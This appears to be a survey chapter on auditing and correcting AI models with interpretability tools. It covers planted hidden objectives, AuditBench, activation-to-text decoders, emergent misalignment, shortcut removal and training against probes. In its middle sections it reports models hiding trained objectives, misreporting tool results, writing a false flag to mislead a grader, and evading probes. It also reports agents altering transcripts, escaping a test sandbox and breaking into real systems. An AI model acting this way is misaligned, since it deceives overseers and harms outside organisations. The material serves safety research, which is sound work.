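In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. They first trained Haiku on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why. Haiku also acted on biases outside the 47, so it had learned the general aim of exploiting its reward model.

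Four teams that knew nothing about this training looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using SAE features, searches of the data and attempts to elicit evidence of it from the model. The fourth had only query access and failed. Since the successful teams all had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

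Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with an auditing agent, a language model that questions the target and uses tools by itself. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without them. The agent may therefore have used the first SAE mainly to search for incriminating text.

### The audit without the training data

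Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with an NLA, which turns activations into text, and a new SAE. They trained both on general text that did not contain the invented documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it had no knowledge of the 2025 audit. It could always exchange messages with the target, and in different runs it also had the NLA, the SAE, a search tool for the training data, or a combination of these.

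The agent had to name the root cause and list as many of the resulting behaviours as it could. To succeed, it had to show in its report that the target knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models; noticing that the target put chocolate in every recipe was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers thought an earlier version of the grading instructions gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause about it. They adjusted the instructions until the grades matched their own on 22 reports, then used the same instructions for every run. The added clause favours the kind of evidence an NLA provides, although it also applied to SAE evidence.

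Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's text for that response described the addition as a known reward model bias. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination: it had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected the separate habits to reward models.

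With access to all the training data, agents also did better with the NLA than without it. But when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they did well by searching alone, and the NLA did not help. These agents did better than those with all the data, which mostly searched the later training stages because they expected the fault to come from there. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of behaviours the agents found.

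Two features of the experiment made the NLA's task easier. First, its verbalizer started as a copy of the target, which had been trained on the invented documents, so the verbalizer's text may partly reflect what the target had learned in general rather than what a particular activation contained. Such text still helps an auditor find the cause, but it is weaker evidence that the target was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe. Second, the researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read. Text from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

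### A benchmark of 56 models

One planted fault is too few to compare auditing tools, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One copy always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour has four versions, making 56 models in all. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from example conversations. All of them were then trained not to confess. Half of the models were trained only to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other half were also penalised for confessing.

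The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives success rates over all the models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
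| Continuing an answer the agent has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but they require more control over the prompt's format than a chat window allows. They worked because a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than ordinary chat.

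The five tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest group, the models trained on documents without a penalty for confessing. On these models, they succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with the penalty, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. On the hardest group, the models trained on conversations with the penalty, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

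Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE tool reported a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

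In other cases, a tool that examines the model's internals clearly helped. With one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that work through prompts.

These results weaken the case that auditors need internal access, but they come from one fairly small agent and one base model, and the benchmark did not include NLAs. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training tends to leave readable traces in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

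### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, a fault that nobody had planted. In one example, the model answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka. The word does not seem to have caused this, because the NLA's text referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "champagne".

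They then looked at five conversations, each ending in a different language. In all five, the NLA's text mentioned that language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The text suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker.

This suggested what the researchers should look for in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint cues. They searched the data and found such pairs, which is good evidence for the explanation because the search could have found none. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would test more directly whether they caused all the switches.

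### A tool result that the model ignored

Automated tests of Opus 4.6 before its release revealed another fault. In one test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. Its answer was correct, but a user would have wrongly believed that the tool had returned it.

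The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and later relied on that answer. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of how SAE features contribute to one another and to a particular output. Each node is a feature at a particular token, and each arrow has a weight that estimates a contribution. In a simple version, the contribution of a feature with activation *z* to a later quantity *y* is

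contribution = *z* · ∂*y*/∂*z*

Suppose *y* is the score of 491 minus the score of 492. A feature for "ends in 91" has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, and a feature for "ends in 92" has an activation of 3 and a gradient of −0.4. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives contributions of 2 and −1.2, for a total of 0.8 in favour of 491.

In the real graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. When it wrote its final answer, it drew on the tool's result, but more strongly on its own earlier one. This agrees with the NLA's account. However, attribution graphs leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and gradients can miss a cause when the output is saturated. Suppressing the "ends in 91" features and checking whether the model then reported 492 would test the explanation directly.

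The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but only the NLA supports this conclusion about intent.

A similar problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Told to complete a task without macros, it used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA's text described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned such a trick. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, so the NLA added only a motive, which is the hardest part to check.

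### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Bad training data can also have effects that seem unrelated to its content. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that after training on deliberately insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

The same year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by using an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after such training. They found several features that corresponded to personas. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Steering the original model towards this feature produced malicious answers, and steering the retrained model away from it reduced them. The feature's activity could also help predict such misbehaviour.

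The narrow training probably strengthened a character that the model had already learned from its original training text. The evidence is stronger than a readable feature alone would provide, because the researchers both increased and decreased the feature's strength, and the behaviour changed accordingly.

SAEs worked much better here than in the audits. One reason may be that the OpenAI team already knew which misbehaviour they wanted to explain and had the earlier model for comparison. An auditor who receives only a finished model has neither advantage.

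### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not rule out better alterations that it had missed.

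The investigators couldn't query the main model, and METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had read its internal state, but acknowledges that tools for reading such long episodes are still immature.

Anthropic used internal evidence to investigate four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to get into a security company's database.

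The model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, and in July Anthropic accepted this as the explanation. By September, the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Its investigators had edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from various points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual tool outputs to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system.

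Most of the evidence for biased reasoning came from behavioural experiments, which require access to the model but not to its activations. Analyses of the activations "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. For an internal research model involved in another incident, they weakly suggested that the model had rationalised the evidence to continue its task.

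Still, the incident shows why developers want something better to monitor than written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

The investigators also failed to trace the biased reasoning to a single root cause in training, such as the identifiable set of bad examples behind the replies in Russian. They found examples of it in reinforcement learning transcripts, but these did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks didn't seem to reward the biased reasoning directly. Adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced it.

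### What interpretability researchers should aim for

The mixed results have contributed to a dispute about whether researchers should try to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had given up that goal for now in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). The team writes that it spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error, without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

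They now recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, its rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The researchers discovered that the tests had stopped working without needing a complete account of the model.

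One commenter on the post objected that researchers who must predict the benefits of their work will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

Leo Gao defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that knowing a network's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening. Gao points to the small circuits in weight-sparse transformers as progress. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two. It agrees that research should be grounded in actual behaviour, but proposes training an explanation system as a whole to predict what a model will do, instead of building it from parts that people understand.

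A year after DeepMind, Anthropic announced a similar change. Its interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

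Another reason is that a growing number of incidents need an explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. Lindsey cautions that tools for translating activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

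A proposal from May 2026 would give interpretability a formal role in model evaluation, alongside benchmark scores. Evaluators would use it to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, detect answers that a model reached through a faulty process, and predict failures. The proposal requires explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The explanation of the Russian replies came close to meeting this standard, because it predicted a particular kind of error in the training data that anyone with access could look for. Claims about what Mythos 5 privately believed are much further from meeting it, since there is no record of its beliefs to check them against.

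## Using explanations to correct a model

Stopping a model from using a confirmed shortcut may lower its overall accuracy, because the shortcut gives the right answer for most test examples. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and take the lowest group accuracy.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

One way to correct a model is to change the loss. In the method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed, a person marks the parts of the training inputs that should not matter. *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if part *i* of example *n* is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

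prediction loss + λ₁ Σₙᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ · ∂(Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)/∂*x*ₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

where *p*ₙₖ is the predicted probability of class *k* for example *n*. The middle term penalises large gradients at the marked parts. With λ₁ = 1,000, a gradient of 0.1 at a marked pixel adds 10 to the loss, while the same gradient at an unmarked pixel adds nothing. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights.

Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so it was 180 for every 3 and 80 for every 7. In the test images, the shade was random. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy matched that of the same network on ordinary digits, about 96%.

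The main drawback is the work of marking examples. On another artificial data set, where two rules worked equally well, the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. To make it switch to the other rule, the researchers had to mark the corners in about 5% of the examples, or in only 50 examples (0.2%) if every training batch included some marked ones. The penalty strength λ₁ is also hard to choose, because validation data often contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. If λ₁ is much higher, the network's predictions become no better than random guesses.

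When nobody knows what to mark, a program can mark the parts of each input where the first model's gradients were largest, then train a second model that has to use other parts. Repeating this gives a series of models. On the digits, the second model already reached normal accuracy, but a later one partly returned to using the squares, so a person still has to examine the models and choose one.

A small gradient does not guarantee that the model ignores a cue, since the gradient is also 0 where the output is saturated. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* objects more generally that a penalty on explanations may change the explanations without correcting the model, because other researchers have shown that a model can be altered to produce arbitrary heat maps while its predictions stay the same.

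### Gains from irrelevant or random penalties

An improvement may also come from penalizing gradients in general, regardless of which regions a person marks. If a person marks every pixel, the method becomes a general gradient penalty, and researchers have known since 1992 that such a penalty can improve accuracy on new data. The experiment with the grey squares did not include this as a control, although there is no obvious reason why a general penalty would make a model favour the digit over the square.

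*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) compared HINT, a method that trains models that answer questions about images to be sensitive to the regions people consider relevant, with control versions trained on irrelevant or random regions. The control versions also improved accuracy. In one example, they answered correctly even though the regions they were most sensitive to did not include the swimmer in the picture.

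The benchmark may be part of the reason. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) studied VQA-CP, a test in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. Several baselines designed to be useless in practice did well on it. One paired questions with random images and trained the model to give the correct answer a low score. A method can therefore do well on this test by discouraging answers common in training, whatever part of the image the model uses. A gain from an explanation penalty is convincing only if it is larger than the gain from a penalty that uses random explanations.

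### Correcting the training examples

A person's corrections can also go into the training data. In explanatory interactive learning, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes briefly, a person sees explanations while the model is training. If an explanation highlights a shortcut, the person adds copies of that example in which noise or another pattern replaces the shortcut. A horse photograph with a source tag might become several horse photographs with noise in place of the tag. The model has to classify these new pictures correctly, so producing a different heat map isn't enough.

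*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* adds the shortcut to the other classes, so that it no longer indicates any one of them. Deleting every example with the shortcut would be simpler, but it would also remove useful pictures of horses. The paper first tests the method on handwritten digits, with 20% of the examples of one digit coloured. Colouring all the test images reduced the accuracy of some networks from about 99% to 10%. After further training with 20% of every digit coloured, accuracy on the coloured images was close to normal.

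Results on ImageNet were mixed. Many training pictures of jigsaw puzzles had the same pattern of cut lines. When the researchers added this pattern to all the validation images, accuracy fell drastically, and the correction raised it to only about 50%. A watermark on pictures of garbage trucks had done little harm, and the correction made almost no difference. Accuracy on unaltered images did not visibly drop in either case.

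Developers of language models can intervene before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability tools to list the concepts that a data set would probably teach a model, and lets the user choose which ones the model should not learn.

### Projecting out a direction

If a shortcut has a direction in activation space, a program can remove it without any retraining. Let *v* be the shortcut's direction, with length 1, and let *z* be the average activation for images without the shortcut. The method in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* replaces each activation *h* with

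*h*′ = *h* − [*v* · (*h* − *z*)] *v*

This sets the amount of the shortcut to its average in clean images and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two units, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *z* = (1, 0). A shortcut of strength 5 moves an average image's activation *h* from (1, 0) to (4, 4). Then *h* − *z* = (3, 4), and its dot product with *v* is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Subtracting 5*v* = (3, 4) from *h* returns the activation to (1, 0).

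Suppose that the first unit also carries legitimate evidence, and that a clean image with a lot of it has the activation (3, 0). This activation differs from the average by (2, 0), whose dot product with *v* is 1.2, so the projection changes the activation to (2.28, −0.96). The first unit is then 1.28 above average instead of 2. The projection removed some of the legitimate evidence because that evidence was not perpendicular to the shortcut.

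The researchers applied the method to a network that classified skin lesions. Colourful plasters appeared only in pictures of a common benign lesion, so a network that relied on them could miss a cancer. When the researchers added the plaster direction *v* to the activations at one layer, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.30. The projection raised it to 0.96. This recovery is not strong evidence for the method, because the formula removes any amount of *v* that someone adds. The result does show that the projection hardly affected ordinary images. The test did not measure accuracy on cancers photographed next to real plasters.

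A control with random directions is more informative. On the coloured digits, projecting out the colour's direction improved accuracy on coloured images, but projecting out a random direction made it much worse, so the benefit depended on finding the right direction.

The method did less well on a network that classified faces as male or female and treated shirt collars as a sign of a man. The direction came from pictures of men with and without collars, and it also picked up uncovered ears. The correction was supposed to help women with collars, but it did not reliably reduce the collar's influence for them. It fixed a larger percentage of the network's wrong answers than it spoiled of the correct ones, but 94% of the answers had been correct to begin with, so overall accuracy fell.

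### Retraining only the last layer

All these corrections should be compared with a simple method that doesn't use explanations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) discard a trained network's last layer and train a new one on a small data set in which every group is equally common. They leave the rest of the network unchanged.

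The main example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Suppose the last layer computes 0.4 × bird + 0.6 × background, where +1 stands for water and −1 for land. A water bird on land then scores −0.2, so the network classifies it as a land bird. In balanced data, the background doesn't predict the bird type, so a new last layer trained on that data can learn to ignore the background.

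Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds well but gave the background too much weight.

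The table compares ordinary training with last-layer retraining on four benchmarks. Three of them concern hair colour in photographs of faces, the logical relation between two sentences, and toxic comments.

| Data set | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
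| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by how common it was in the training data, so they fall when a model stops using a cue that usually worked. The results were similar to those of Group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. Retraining one layer takes only minutes.

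The main requirement of last-layer retraining is balanced data, because someone has to know the shortcut and label examples for it. An explanation can help identify the shortcut. The method can also fail when the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly and is much simpler than the real task. In one experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, the top half of each image was a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half was a car or a truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle, they could not recover the vehicle well from the network's activations. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but left the model susceptible to shortcuts.

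When balanced data isn't available, a developer can penalise the network for relying on a concept direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* adds a loss term, the average squared attribution of the output to a direction *v*. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is similar but applies to marked pixels instead of a concept. The network can still represent the background as long as the background doesn't affect its answer. On a version of Waterbirds where every training background matched the bird, the method raised worst-group accuracy to its ceiling. That experiment started from DINOv2, which is newer than the network in the table, so the two results are not directly comparable.

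### Switching off features in a language model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked whether a person could remove a shortcut without balanced data or knowing in advance what the shortcut was. They trained a classifier on activations from the small language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

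Their method, SHIFT, first estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy. This left 67 features. A person looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. The researchers set these 55 to zero, then optionally trained the classifier further on the same biased data. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

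| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last row is close to what last-layer retraining would do, so a developer with balanced labels would have little reason to inspect features. Without balanced labels, SHIFT came within three percentage points of the same result, but it depended on the SAE. When Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT with neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to switch off, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

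SHIFT requires training SAEs and having a person inspect their features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied SHIFT to the larger Gemma-2-2B, used a language model instead of a person to judge the features, and again made a biased classifier more accurate.

Suppressing a single feature may have little effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an image classifier one at a time, and no prediction changed. The evidence for each class was spread over many features and parts of the image.

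### Keeping a trait out during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a language model something its developers didn't intend, as when training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious in general. Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains, so that training cannot make use of it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer compares activations before and after an ordinary round of fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they differ, and picks out those that represent the unwanted concept. A new round of fine-tuning then replaces each activation *h* with

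*h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted ones. This is the earlier projection for several directions at once, with *z* set to zero.

The developer has to recognise the right directions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this step with a method that needs no labels. The method aims to stop fine-tuning from making the model newly reliant on a concept, without deleting the concept, which the model may need for legitimate purposes. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code, it removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task.

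*BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead picks a small set of features that control the misaligned behaviour and discourages training from strengthening them. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at its task. But the misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued long enough, apparently because the model had begun to use other features or layers.

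In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite approach, preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait during training. It uses a persona vector, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the difference between the average activations for responses with and without the trait. Suppose the training examples call for flattery of strength 3. If the added vector supplies all 3, training doesn't push the weights toward flattery, and the flattery disappears when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies only 2, training changes the weights to supply the remaining 1.

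In practice, the effect is much less consistent. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught them either to flatter or to make things up. Without steering, the models showed these traits 89 to 100% of the time. With the strongest steering, they flattered 28 to 76% of the time, depending on the model, and made things up 70 to 95% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs.

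Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, which a knowledge test would not measure. On one benchmark, steering against making things up lowered the success rate of attacks from 61% to 22% on one model and from 91% to 6% on another. Much of this drop may have come from undoing damage caused by the fine-tuning data. Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. It raised the attack success rate from 8.2% to 11.9% on one model, and raised compliance with unsafe prompts in a different test from 42% to 59% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

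Penalising a model's reliance on an unwanted feature can also correct it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes a case in which a set of preferred and rejected answers taught models to flatter users, although no single example was responsible. Changing only the data or the ordinary loss did not solve the problem. Penalising the effect of flattery on the model's preference between two answers reduced flattery in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without harming their general abilities.

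### Training against a probe

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training signal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes on a model's activations to reward it for retracting or correcting its own false statements. This reduced hallucinations by 58%, but that figure combines the effects of training and of choosing the best of 32 samples.

Training a model against a probe can change the probe's output without removing the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the probe reads only the first of two units, training can move the information to the second. The probe then no longer detects the problem, and the developer has lost a way to find it.

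*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that this happens. The researchers took models that complied with harmful requests and trained a probe to give harmful text a score *z* above 0. They then trained the models to minimise the average of max(0, 1 + *z*) over the tokens they wrote, which penalises every token scoring above −1, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary prompts. When the probe stayed fixed, the model's probe score improved but the model remained harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmfulness fell substantially, and the selected models kept at least 95% of their general performance. A new probe could still detect harmful text about as well as before.

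The corrected models rarely refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The recipe passes a probe that scores only the response, but the user gets no indication that the model has recognised a dangerous request.

A fixed probe can work if the model cannot alter what the probe reads. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* had a frozen copy of the original model read the trained model's text, and used a fixed direction in the copy's activations as the reward. The trained model could improve its score only by writing something different. At the same level of general performance, this produced less harmful models than continuously updated probes did, and the harmful behaviour was easier to detect afterwards.

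The same distinction mattered in experiments on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The original probe became much less accurate when the gradient passed through its score into the activations, even though hacking decreased, but it remained largely reliable when training used the score only as a reward for the text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had found a similar pattern. Toxicity remained detectable when training used probes to choose between pairs of answers, but when the probe's score was added to the loss, the model partly evaded the probe and the method worked no better than simpler ones. In both studies, new probes could usually still detect the concept.

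But a new linear probe can fail even when the information is still there. Suppose two units are each +1 or −1 equally often, and a concept is present whenever they have the same sign. The activations with the concept are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without it are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, so a linear probe fails. Yet the product of the two units is 1 with the concept and −1 without it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found hidden information of this general kind on Waterbirds after projecting out the background's direction. A developer who checked only with linear probes would have concluded that the background information had been removed.

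Training a new probe also requires labelled examples. Developers can collect these for toxic text or reward hacking, but they lack them for a hidden goal, so they could not tell whether training had removed the goal or only stopped the old probe from detecting it.

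## Whether robust models are easier to explain, and explanations themselves robust

The corrections so far target cues that people can name, such as a background or a watermark. Image classifiers also react to changes too small for anyone to notice. An attacker can create an adversarial example by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog so that a network confidently labels it "cat". Networks trained to withstand these attacks have clearer gradients, which raised hopes that they would also be easier to explain.

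### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The attacker adds a change δ to the input *x* and must keep δ within a limit ε. The limit may apply to each pixel separately, so that with ε = 8/255 no pixel changes by more than 8 brightness levels, or to the total length of δ. The usual attack repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and moves back inside the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

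Adversarial training makes this attack part of every training step. It looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss after the attacker has made the worst change allowed:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(*x* + δ, *y*; θ)]

This takes much more computing power than ordinary training, and it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain this loss with a made-up task in which the label *y* is +1 or −1. One feature equals *y* 95% of the time, and many others are only weakly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with an average of 0.03*y* and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average is correct about 99.9% of the time.

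An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06, a small fraction of its noise, changes the average from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this task, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

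### Gradients that look like the object

Tsipras and colleagues also compared the gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and part of ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. When the researchers let attacks change the images much more than in training, the altered images for a standard network looked like noisy copies of the originals, but those for an adversarially trained network often looked like members of another class.

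The researchers judged all this by eye and called their experiments exploratory. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* reports that other ways of making networks robust have the same effect, but notes that claims that robust networks match human vision are based mostly on visualisations.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer an explanation that is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier's label is the sign of *x* · *z*, where *z* is a list of weights. The gradient is then *z* for every input, and the shortest change that reaches the decision boundary has the length

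ρ = |*x* · *z*| / ‖*z*‖

Etmann and colleagues measure how much a gradient resembles the image *x* by their alignment, |*x* · gradient| / ‖gradient‖. For this classifier, the alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary.

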